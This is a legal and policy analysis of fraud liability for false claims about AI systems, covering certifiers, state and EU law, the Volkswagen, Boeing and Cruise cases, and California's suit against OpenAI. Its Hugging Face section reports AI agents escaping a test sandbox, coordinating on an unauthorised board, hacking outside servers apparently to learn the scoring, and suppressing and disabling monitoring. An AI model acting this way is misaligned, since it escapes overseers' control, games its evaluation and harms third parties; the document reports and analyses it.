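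For these private certificates, the victims would mostly have to use ordinary law. The certifier could withdraw the certificate and sue for breach of contract if the developer had promised to provide accurate information. It could also sue for fraud, but its losses might be limited to the cost of repeating the work and some damage to its reputation. A hospital that relied on the certificate may have a better claim, because a certificate is meant to pass information on to others, and a company can be liable for a lie if it expected the person it lied to to pass the substance on to someone who would act on it.

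Wire fraud could apply too, but prosecutors would need to identify the right victim. In *Cleveland v. United States* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a state gambling licence was not property in the hands of the issuing state, so lying to get one was not by itself a scheme to obtain property from the state. A court might well say the same of an AI certificate. But if the developer wanted the certificate to win contracts, prosecutors could treat the lie to the certifier as a step in a scheme to obtain customers' money. Their case would be harder if the developer wanted the certificate only to impress politicians.

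People physically injured by a certified model may sometimes have a claim even if they never relied on the certificate. In *Randi W. v. Muroc* (1997), former employers wrote glowing references for a school administrator that left out complaints of sexual misconduct, and a student said he later assaulted her at his new school. California's Supreme Court allowed her to sue the former employers, although she never saw the references, because the new school had relied on them when hiring him. A developer that deceives a certifier about a dangerous model seems closely comparable to those employers, but victims would still have to prove that the deception led to their injuries. That would be difficult if an attacker used the model to harm them but could have used another.

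California's SB 53 may already cover some lies to private certifiers, because its ban on false statements about catastrophic risk isn't limited to statements made publicly or to officials. If a developer gave a certifier a forged log that made a chemical-weapons safeguard look stronger than it was, the state attorney general could argue that the developer had made a false statement about its management of catastrophic risk. The law's wording seems to support this argument, but the argument would not apply to certificates on subjects such as discrimination or medical accuracy.

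European law deals with the problem more directly for high-risk systems. Article 99 of the AI Act penalises misleading answers to a notified body's requests in the same way as misleading answers to a public authority. The rule would not apply to the developer with the 99.9% claim, because notified bodies do not certify general-purpose models. It also covers only replies to requests, not information the provider volunteers, so a notified body should ask for all test results in writing.

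American law already bars officers and directors of listed companies from making materially false or misleading statements to the accountants auditing the company's books, even if the statements never reach an investor. Congress and the SEC tightened the rules against misleading auditors after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. The FRONTIER Act could include a similar rule by extending its penalty for misrepresentation to anything a developer knowingly misrepresents to an IVO or compliance auditor. Trahan's revisions would expand independent verification, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), but it is unclear without the full text whether they would close this gap.

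## What has happened to companies that made false claims?

Volkswagen and Boeing both deceived public authorities whose approval they needed. Volkswagen pleaded guilty, and two of its staff went to American prisons. Boeing avoided a conviction, and a jury acquitted the only employee prosecutors charged. Companies that exaggerated what their AI could do have mostly had to correct their advertising or pay small penalties. California is now suing OpenAI over its statements about safety, but the state's allegations were unproven when it filed them in November 2026.

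### Volkswagen

To sell a diesel car in the United States, Volkswagen needed a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency that the car met pollution limits. The certificate depended on laboratory tests in which the car followed a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. It ran the pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 590,000 cars in the United States and 11 million worldwide had such software.

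Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy when a non-profit, the International Council on Clean Transportation, paid them to measure diesel emissions on ordinary roads. In 2014 they reported that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit, but they did not know why. For more than a year Volkswagen told regulators that technical faults were to blame, and it recalled cars for an update that did not solve the problem. It admitted the deception in September 2015, when regulators were withholding approval for its 2016 diesels.

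Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods using false statements. It paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil penalties. Buying back cars and settling claims around the world brought the total cost to more than €30 billion.

A US court sentenced James Liang, an engineer who helped develop Volkswagen's emissions-cheating software, to 40 months in prison, and Oliver Schmidt, a manager who misled regulators, to seven years. In May 2025 a German court convicted four former managers and engineers of fraud and sentenced two of them to prison. Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive at the time, resigned in 2015 and denies wrongdoing. A German court suspended his trial because of his health.

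### Boeing

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilot's command. Boeing first designed it to work only at high speed, then extended it to the low speeds of takeoff and landing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) needed to know this to decide how much training pilots required. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training, so it had a financial reason to keep the training short.

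Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, learned of the change in November 2016. He wrote to a colleague that he had lied to the regulators "unknowingly", because he had already described the older version to them. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that its staff then failed to correct the FAA's understanding. The FAA left MCAS out of its report on pilot training, and the manuals for American airlines did not mention it. FAA staff did not learn that the software worked at low speed until after a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018. A second crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

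Prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States but agreed to drop the charge if the company met certain conditions for three years. Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, of which less than a tenth was a criminal fine. Most of the rest went to airlines, and $500 million went to the victims' families.

In 2024 the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms. In 2025 the department instead agreed not to prosecute if Boeing paid or invested a further $1.1 billion, including $455 million for its own safety, quality and compliance programmes. The judge dismissed the charge in November 2025, over the objections of some of the victims' families.

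Forkner was the only person prosecutors charged over the deception, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had withheld information from him and that he was a scapegoat. The case illustrates how hard it is to convict an individual when some employees know the facts and others talk to the regulator. Boeing paid $200 million and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, paid $1 million to settle the securities regulator's allegations that they had misled investors about the aircraft's safety. Neither admitted the allegations.

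### Cruise

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 a car driven by a person hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

Cruise publicly suggested that its car had stopped on impact and did not mention the dragging. The next day, its staff tried to show regulators a video of the whole incident. A law firm Cruise later hired to investigate found that a poor internet connection had interrupted the video in some meetings, and that staff who knew about the dragging did not point it out. California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later.

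Cruise also sent the federal road safety agency a written report that described the collision but left out the dragging. In November 2024 it admitted that it had filed a false report to influence the agency's investigation. It paid a $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement that let it avoid a conviction if it complied for three years. It had already agreed to pay the agency a $1.5 million civil penalty. These sums were small for a company that had cost General Motors billions of dollars. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more, because it could no longer run its driverless service in San Francisco.

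Investors sued General Motors, Cruise and several executives in December 2023, alleging that they had misled the market about the technology and the accident. The executives had described the cars as "fully driverless" and as having "Level 4 autonomy". In March 2025 a federal court in Michigan let the claims about "Level 4" proceed and rejected those about "fully driverless".

Cruise argued that "fully driverless" and "Level 4" meant the same thing. But "Level 4" comes from a standard published by SAE International, an engineering body, and means that the system does all the driving under stated conditions without relying on a person to take over. In November 2023 *The New York Times* reported that Cruise's remote staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles, which cast doubt on whether the cars met that description. Pao and colleagues explain that the court thought investors would understand "fully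 driverless" to mean only that nobody sat in the car as a safety driver, and in that sense the claim was true.

The court also compared Cruise's public account of the accident with regulators' records. It found the discrepancies large enough to support the allegations that Cruise made false statements with the state of mind required for fraud. This was a preliminary ruling on whether the investors' allegations, if true, would amount to fraud. It does not establish that Cruise defrauded anyone, and other courts do not have to follow it.

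### What the ruling means for certified AI claims

If a developer says that its model "refuses 99.9% of requests under the first edition of the refusal standard", a court could use the standard to decide what the claim means. This would probably be easier than interpreting "Level 4", because the refusal standard would specify a repeatable test. SAE levels depend on how the manufacturer designed the system to work, so two engineers might disagree about the level of a car that often needs remote help.

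A claim in everyday language may be true in a much weaker sense than the developer wants buyers to believe. For example, "independently tested for safety" could be true of a model that failed the test. Pao and colleagues advise companies to use plain, non-technical words in public, but a developer that advertises a certificate cannot easily do so, because the certificate ties its claim to the standard's definitions.

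Reports to regulators may also become evidence against AI developers. Pao and colleagues note that from January 2027 New York will require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. If a developer told a regulator on Monday that its safeguards had failed, then told investors on Friday that they had never failed, the investors' lawyers would have a dated record of what the company knew. A genuine certificate could help the defence by showing that the developer had good reason to believe its claim.

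### False claims about accuracy and capability

Regulators and prosecutors have also acted against several smaller companies that sold AI products. The table gives the authorities' account of each case. All of these companies except Nate settled, and a settlement is not a court finding that the allegations were true.

| Company and product | What it claimed | What the authority said | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
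| Pieces Technologies, which summarises hospital patients' records | A "severe hallucination" rate below 0.001% | The figure was probably inaccurate; Texas published no rate of its own | Settlement with Texas in 2024, no fine |
| Workado, which detects AI-written text | 98% accuracy | 53% on general text | FTC order in 2025, no fine |
| IntelliVision, which makes facial recognition software | Training on millions of faces, and no racial or gender bias | Training on images of about 100,000 people, and no adequate evidence that it was free of bias | FTC order in 2025, no fine |
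| Delphia, an investment adviser | Machine learning that used its clients' personal data to choose investments | It did not use the data this way | $225,000 penalty from the SEC in 2024 |
| Nate, a shopping app | AI that completed purchases without human help, except in unusual cases | An automation rate of effectively 0% | Federal prosecutors charged its founder in 2025 |

The Pieces claim amounts to fewer than one severe error in 100,000 summaries. By the formula used for refusal rates, a tester would need about 300,000 summaries without a severe error to support it with 95% confidence. The tester would also need a definition of "severe". Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed that if it advertised such figures, it would explain what they meant and how it had calculated them.

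Workado's case shows how a narrow result can turn into a false general claim. According to the FTC, the company advertised a detector trained on a wide range of writing, including blog posts, but its model was suited only to academic text and did little better than chance on general text. IntelliVision said its software was among the most accurate on the market, but the FTC pointed out that its algorithms were not among the 100 best in tests run by NIST. Having an independent benchmark made the claim much easier to challenge.

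The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It can order the company to stop, and then seek more than $50,000 for each violation of the order. Workado and IntelliVision paid nothing for their earlier claims, but their orders require them to have evidence for similar claims in future.

The cases against Delphia and Nate are closer to ordinary fraud cases, because the authorities had evidence of what the companies knew. According to the SEC, Delphia admitted to the agency's examiners in 2021 that it had not used clients' data as advertised, but kept making similar claims. Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million from investors. Prosecutors allege that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand, and that Saniger restricted employees' access to the automation figures. He has been indicted on two charges and faces up to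 20 years in prison on each if convicted.

Investors also bring their own cases. Pao and colleagues cite a Cornerstone Research count of 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025, up 7% from 2024 and 129% from 2023. Those percentages imply 15 suits in 2024 and seven in 2023. The count includes all suits filed, regardless of outcome.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. One of them was unreleased, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Agents running on the models escaped from a "sandbox", an environment OpenAI had meant to isolate from the internet, and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI said they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to reach Hugging Face's servers, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking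 Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on a board OpenAI hadn't authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. It called the attack a "warning shot" and promised better-isolated test environments and faster intervention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

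Whether OpenAI lied depends on what it had told people about its precautions. An accident on this scale does not by itself show that it lied, because precautions can fail even when a company has described them honestly.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law.

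The allegation of false statements falls under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. "Fraudulent" is broader here than in an ordinary fraud case, because the state has to show that the public was likely to be deceived but not that OpenAI knew its statements were false. The nuisance claim concerns the danger from OpenAI's development and testing, so it could succeed even if everything the company said was true.

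The complaint's introduction contrasts OpenAI's alleged assurances with its alleged conduct.

| What OpenAI allegedly told the public | What California alleges |
|---|---|
| It kept its experiments under strict control and constant oversight | It ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped |
| It tested models in sandboxes strong enough to contain them | Agents reached the internet and attacked other organisations |
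| It had appropriate safeguards throughout development | It broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak |

"Constant oversight" is probably the easiest of these assurances to test, since the state says OpenAI learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. "Appropriate safeguards" is much vaguer. The introduction mostly paraphrases the assurances, but the Cruise ruling suggests their exact words could decide whether they were misleading. It could also matter whether OpenAI "ignored" the warning signs or "missed" them, because ignoring them would suggest knowledge or recklessness, while missing them might be only carelessness.

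The complaint also criticises OpenAI for removing safeguards from its experimental models. Testers need a version without filters to find out what a model can do, so removing them would be misleading only if OpenAI had led people to believe that the filters were on.

OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents in tests more than 80 times, according to a complaint by California Attorney General Rob Bonta. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which could suggest 80 similar attacks. IBTimes UK points out that these are incidents OpenAI reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. They are still evidence against any claim that OpenAI strictly controlled its tests, particularly if many of them happened before it made the claim.

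Bonta also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. The disclosure could help the state show that OpenAI's earlier assurances were inaccurate, but it does not prove that OpenAI knew about the weakness when it made them.

The complaint's title page does not cite SB 53, California's newer ban on false statements about catastrophic risk. That law might have been harder for the state to use, because it has the same casualty and damage thresholds as the FRONTIER Act, and nobody has reported harm on that scale from the Hugging Face attack. However, the Unfair Competition Law lets the state sue over breaches of other laws.

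### What OpenAI could have to pay or change

California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and return money and profits gained through unfair competition. It also seeks $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026).

The total would depend on how the court counted violations. If it counted 80 losses of control, each of the two named defendants would owe $200,000. The total could be far larger if the court counted every person who received a misleading statement. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for its misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, based on roughly 240,000 violations at $1,250 each.

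The case could also reveal evidence that outside assessors have not seen. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor interviewed in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), thinks it could produce a fuller account of what happened because the state can demand OpenAI's records. Myrow adds that the public may learn much less if the parties settle before trial.

### How OpenAI has responded

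OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI also announced its agreements with embedded assessors on the day California sued. These steps may make future tests safer, but they do not show whether OpenAI's earlier assurances were accurate. Pusateri did not address that question in the remarks news organisations quoted.

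The two sides also disagree about the state's investigation. The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI told Myrow's programme that it had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had not stonewalled. It also said it had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack, but the state points to an OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government health statistics website in June. A judge could settle the subpoena dispute fairly easily by comparing what the state requested with what it received.

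### Other states and the FTC

Other states had already sued OpenAI, mostly over ChatGPT's effects on its users. Florida sued in June 2026 under its law on deceptive and unfair trade practices. Its Attorney General accuses OpenAI of hiding serious risks and suppressing internal warnings while marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children. Florida also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable, whereas California's suit names only the two organisations. The Associated Press counted at least eight states with such cases by November.

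The Hugging Face attack led to further investigations. On 3 August a coalition of 15 states demanded that OpenAI explain it, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena three weeks later. A subpoena is a demand for evidence and does not mean the state has found a violation.

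The FTC has two inquiries that involve frontier developers. In September 2025 it ordered companies that offer companion chatbots to explain what they had told users and parents about the products' risks. Pao and colleagues note that the FTC can demand such information without alleging lawbreaking. In September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was also investigating the AI industry more broadly, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Myrow describes this broader investigation as a response to the Hugging Face attack, although Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. The investigation was still open in mid-November, and Myrow warned that such investigations can take years.

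## Does fraud liability make developers more truthful?

Fraud liability deters companies from lying when they expect to lose more than they would gain. Studies of finance and health care suggest that it can work, mainly where employees have good reason to report what they know. The false-statement rules for AI developers are too new for their effect to have been measured, but the fines in American state laws look too small to deter the largest companies on their own.

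### When does a lie pay?

Let G be the developer's gain from a false claim, p the chance that somebody exposes and proves it, and S the total cost to the developer if that happens. The lie is a bad bet if

p × S > G.

In the running example, the developer gained $100,000 from the lie because the hospital overpaid by that amount. If the chance of exposure is 10%, the penalty must exceed $1 million to deter the lie, and $1 million is the most Illinois can impose for a first violation. If the same advertisement persuades 1,000 hospitals, the gain is $100 million and the penalty must exceed $1 billion.

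In practice, managers may misjudge the chance that a lie will be exposed, and whoever approves it may collect a bonus and leave before anyone pays a penalty.

Nobody knows the probability of detection, p, for false AI claims, but *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. The paper compares former clients of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, with other large American companies. After Andersen collapsed in 2002, its former clients came under extra scrutiny, which made their existing frauds more likely to surface. If only a third of frauds are detected, a penalty has to be more than three times the gain to deter fraud.

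Reuters, citing one unnamed source, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year. The table uses that figure only to show how large the penalties would be for a developer of this size. Two of the penalties in the table are for defying a shutdown order. One of these comes from the AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

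| Violation | Maximum penalty | Compared with revenue of $65 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| False statement, Illinois, first violation | $1 million | 8 minutes of revenue |
| False statement, Illinois, later violations | $3 million | 24 minutes of revenue |
| False transparency report, FRONTIER Act (proposed) | $1 million a day | 0.6% of daily revenue |
| Defying an emergency order, FRONTIER Act (proposed) | $10 million a day | 5.6% of daily revenue |
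| Defying an emergency order, AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | $20 million a day | 11% of daily revenue |
| Misleading answer to the European Commission, AI Act | 3% of annual turnover | $1.95 billion |

A fine that is a small share of a developer's revenue can still be many times what it gains from a minor lie. But deterring the lie to 1,000 hospitals would take a penalty above $300 million if the chance of exposure were one in three, and that is a hundred times the highest Illinois fine for a single violation. The European maximum would be enough even if the chance of exposure were only about 5%, but it applies to answers given to the Commission, not to advertisements.

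A daily fine can also become a running cost. Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a bill that would fine developers $1 million for each day they operated an advanced model without joining a government evaluation programme. A year of fines would total $365 million, which a company with $65 billion in revenue could pay if it faced no other consequences.

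Usually something else does happen. Customers sue or leave, and regulators can withdraw permits, which hurt Cruise far more than its criminal fine did.

### Will insiders report it?

A developer's employees are the people most likely to know about a deleted test run. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the False Claims Act often lets whistleblowers share in what the government recovers, compared with 14% in industries without such rewards.

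The difference suggests that money encourages employees to speak up, although health care staff may also find fraud easier to spot, for example in bills. Of the employees whom the researchers could identify, 82% said they had lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their duties changed after speaking up.

*Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) examined whether the rewards Congress introduced after the financial crisis for reporting securities fraud prevent fraud as well as expose it. The study compared companies newly exposed to such rewards with companies that had already faced similar state rewards because state pension funds held their shares. The likelihood of accounting fraud fell by 12% to 22% at the newly exposed companies relative to the others.

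*Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (Leder-Luis, 2023) compares Medicare spending on the types of care disputed in major whistleblower cases with spending on similar care. Settlements of $1.9 billion were associated with savings of about $19 billion, because providers stopped billing for the disputed services. These cases were large and successful, so an average case probably deters less fraud.

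AI insiders can have a lot to lose. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

Suppose a federal agency overpays $2 million for a falsely certified model, across 12 invoices. Under the False Claims Act, the developer would owe three times the loss plus a penalty for each invoice. ArentFox Schiff's *Baseline, Not a Finish Line* (2026) puts that penalty at up to $28,619 per claim, which would bring the total to about $6.3 million. Whistleblowers normally receive 15% to 30% of the recovery, here roughly $950,000 to $1.9 million. If the developer's gain equals the agency's loss, the developer would lose money on average by lying once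 the chance of exposure passes about 32%.

The reward is available only when government money is involved, and it may not last. Defendants are challenging the constitutionality of these private suits with new urgency, according to *Some Major Whistleblower Decisions of 2026* (2026), a law firm's survey from April.

Illinois offers AI whistleblowers protection but no reward, and small fines would limit what a reward could achieve there. A bill summarised by congress.wiki would give people who report breaches of export controls 10% to 30% of the civil penalties collected. The same share of a $3 million fine would be $300,000 to $900,000, much less than Kokotajlo risked.

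The protection is also narrow. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that preceded the signed law protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for telling state or federal officials, or certain people inside the company, about a breach of the Act or a danger from a catastrophic risk. A false statement about catastrophic risk is a breach, so an engineer in such a role who told the attorney general about a forged refusal test would be protected.

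But the list of people to whom employees can report with legal protection does not include the press or the outside auditor. An engineer who told the auditor about the forgery would have to rely on other laws for protection, even though the auditor might be best able to check the story. Adding auditors and licensed verifiers to the list would be a small and probably useful change.

California's SB 53 has drawn similar complaints. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection. Sayidali and colleagues object that the law protects warnings about danger only if the risk meets its high threshold for a catastrophe. They prefer Senator Chuck Grassley's federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect reports of any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety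 or national security. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill would also cover former employees and contractors. Grassley tried to speed it through the Senate in September, but it was still pending in November.

Any protection against retaliation depends on proving that retaliation happened. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies, and outsiders have little way to tell who is right.

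### Signatures and licences

After Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required the chief executives and chief financial officers of listed companies to personally certify their financial reports. Knowingly certifying a false report can lead to prison. The idea transfers easily to AI. An executive who must certify that a model refuses 99.9% of dangerous requests has a reason to ask the engineers for every test result, and will find it harder to claim later that they didn't know about the failures. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed quarterly safety certifications under penalty of perjury, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), though she has not yet introduced a bill.

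The evidence for signatures is weaker than for whistleblower rewards. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, studied large companies whose executives had to certify their accounts by August 2002. Investors reacted the same way to companies that certified on time and those that did not. They may have already known which accounts to distrust, or they may have thought a signature added nothing.

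*Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) found that after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies manipulated their accounting estimates less but changed their actual business more to meet profit targets, for example by cutting research. The study compares periods before and after the Act, so the accounting scandals that preceded it may explain part of the shift. A developer deterred by liability from falsifying a model's refusal rate might likewise test the model on easier requests and report the result honestly.

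Prosecution under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act does not guarantee a conviction. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth was the first chief executive tried under it. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty. A civil court, where the standard of proof is lower, later ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

Loss of a licence can cost far more than a fine. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced around the start of December 2026, would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). If a new model would earn $5 billion a year, a 60-day delay would cost about $820 million in sales. But officials might not dare to stop a company that hospitals and government departments depend on. Arthur Andersen's criminal conviction in 2002 effectively destroyed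 the firm, even though the Supreme Court overturned it three years later. Officials could more plausibly carry out a threat to suspend one certificate or block one release.

### Developers may say less

Lawyers already advise companies to be cautious in their claims about AI. Pao and colleagues recommend plain, non-technical language, which would make developers' claims less informative. They also advise companies to document the factual basis for each AI claim before making it, which would make claims more accurate.

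*Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2009) examined companies involved in 827 securities suits over their disclosures between 1996 and 2005. After the suits, the companies gave investors less information. This finding supports the objection, but it is weaker evidence about companies that only fear a suit, because the study covers companies that investors had already sued.

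Buyers can discourage developers from staying silent. If any developer can get its refusal rate certified cheaply, a hospital may reasonably treat a developer's silence about that rate as a bad sign. This works less well for claims that require a multimillion-dollar audit, because a good developer might stay silent to save money.

Requiring disclosure is a fuller answer. The Illinois General Assembly's text requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a model, in a machine-readable format that helps others verify the claims. A developer could still run fewer assessments, so a disclosure rule also needs to require testing.

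### A knowledge requirement may reward not looking

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its model falls short of 99.9%, and admitting this would cost it $50 million in sales. Running the test would then cost it an expected $15 million in lost sales, plus the cost of the testing itself. If the law penalized only knowing lies, the developer would save that money by not running the test.

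*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. The research found that the system encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, so serious problems persisted even when companies followed the required procedures.

Courts already treat recklessness and wilful blindness much like knowledge, so a manager who cancels a test after seeing warning signs can be liable. A developer could still escape liability by arranging its work so that warning signs never appear, unless the law also penalises claims made without a reasonable basis. Even then, with a one in three chance of exposure, the penalty in this example would have to exceed $150 million before testing became the cheaper choice.

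Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough records benefit developers. They cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good documentation can considerably reduce a nuclear operator's exposure to liability. This is plausible for careful operators, but careless ones would be creating evidence against themselves, so the companies that most need to keep good records are the least likely to do so voluntarily.

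### Can the government compel disclosure?

The US Constitution does not protect fraud, so the free-speech objection gives little protection to a developer that chooses to advertise a false refusal rate. The objection applies mainly to the duty to publish, and the remedy for vague language depends on that duty.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has sued over a California law that makes developers of generative AI describe their training data. On 4 March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued, reasoning that consumers could use the information to judge a model's quality and reliability. Pao and colleagues point out that this did not settle whether the law is constitutional, and xAI was appealing as of June.

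Akerman, an American law firm, sets out the main precedents in its analysis of the Illinois law. Under *Zauderer*, the government may require companies to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception. Courts are much stricter when a law makes people deliver a contested message. In *NIFLA v. Becerra*, the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made crisis pregnancy centres tell clients about state-sponsored abortion services. An appeals court objected to a California law that required social media companies to reveal their opinions on what counts as hate speech.

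By these tests, the statement "the model refused 2,994 of 3,000 requests in the first edition of the refusal standard" looks safely factual. A compulsory statement that the model's benefits outweigh its risks looks more like an opinion. A disclosure law is therefore easier to defend if it requires test results and incident dates and leaves the overall verdict to an assessor.

xAI brought another suit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, arguing that its definition forced developers to take sides in a political dispute. The federal government supported xAI, and Colorado repealed the law before it took effect. Akerman notes that the law was already in political trouble, so the repeal is weak evidence that the argument would have won. The firm expects the Illinois law to fare better but doubts that courts will consider it seriously before the middle of 2027.

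### Which standard of liability?

The table applies three liability standards to a false certified claim. The choice of standard matters most for the developer whose AI judge misclassified nine dangerous answers as refusals.

| Standard | Developer knew about the failures | Developer never checked the judge | Developer checked carefully and was still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge or recklessness | Liable | Usually not liable | Not liable |
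| Negligence | Liable | Liable | Not liable |
| Strict liability | Liable | Liable | Liable |

Under a negligence standard, a developer can't avoid liability by not checking its claims, but a court must decide how much checking is enough. The court can require more than is customary in the industry. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a court faulted a tugboat's owner for not having a working radio receiver aboard, although most tugboats had none, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost. A developer could similarly be negligent for skipping a $6,000 check of the judge used in its evaluations, even if none of its competitors ran one.

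Under strict liability, no one has to prove that the developer was careless. This suits certified claims better than most because the certificate specifies the model version, the test and the dates. Suppose that after honest testing a 2% chance remains that the claim is false, and a false claim would mean refunding $100,000 to each of 1,000 hospitals. The expected cost is $2 million, so the developer has reason to spend up to that amount on removing the doubt, or to claim a lower figure, such as 99.8%. Adding large punitive fines would be hard to justify if the developer had done everything right, and could lead it to claim nothing.

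Under a sensible rule, a developer would refund customers whenever a certified claim proves false, pay a civil penalty if it was careless, and face prosecution only if it knew the claim was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Contract law already provides something close to these refunds when a seller promises a specific refusal rate.

A safe harbour could reduce the penalty for developers that correct mistakes quickly. For example, the law could waive the penalty if the developer told its certifier and customers within 14 days of discovering the error. The developer should lose this protection if it lied from the start, or if it spoke up only after an investigator contacted it. Otherwise it could wait until it was about to be exposed and then correct the claim without penalty.

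Evidence on safe harbours is indirect. In 1995, Congress gave business forecasts some legal protection. *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms* (Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson, 2001) examined 523 technology and pharmaceutical companies and found that afterwards more companies issued forecasts and the number of forecasts rose. This suggests that legal protection can encourage companies to speak, but the 1995 change protected predictions, not corrections of past errors.

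### What fraud liability cannot reach

Better fraud law would not help a hospital whose supplier tested its model carefully, believed the result and was wrong. A refund might cover the overpayment, but it would not compensate a patient who was harmed by following the model's dangerous answer.

Fraud liability also does nothing about a developer that tells the truth about a dangerous model. If a company announces that its model answers one in ten requests for help with chemical weapons, and sells it anyway, it has not deceived anyone. A larger penalty for lying would, if anything, encourage such frankness without making the model safer.

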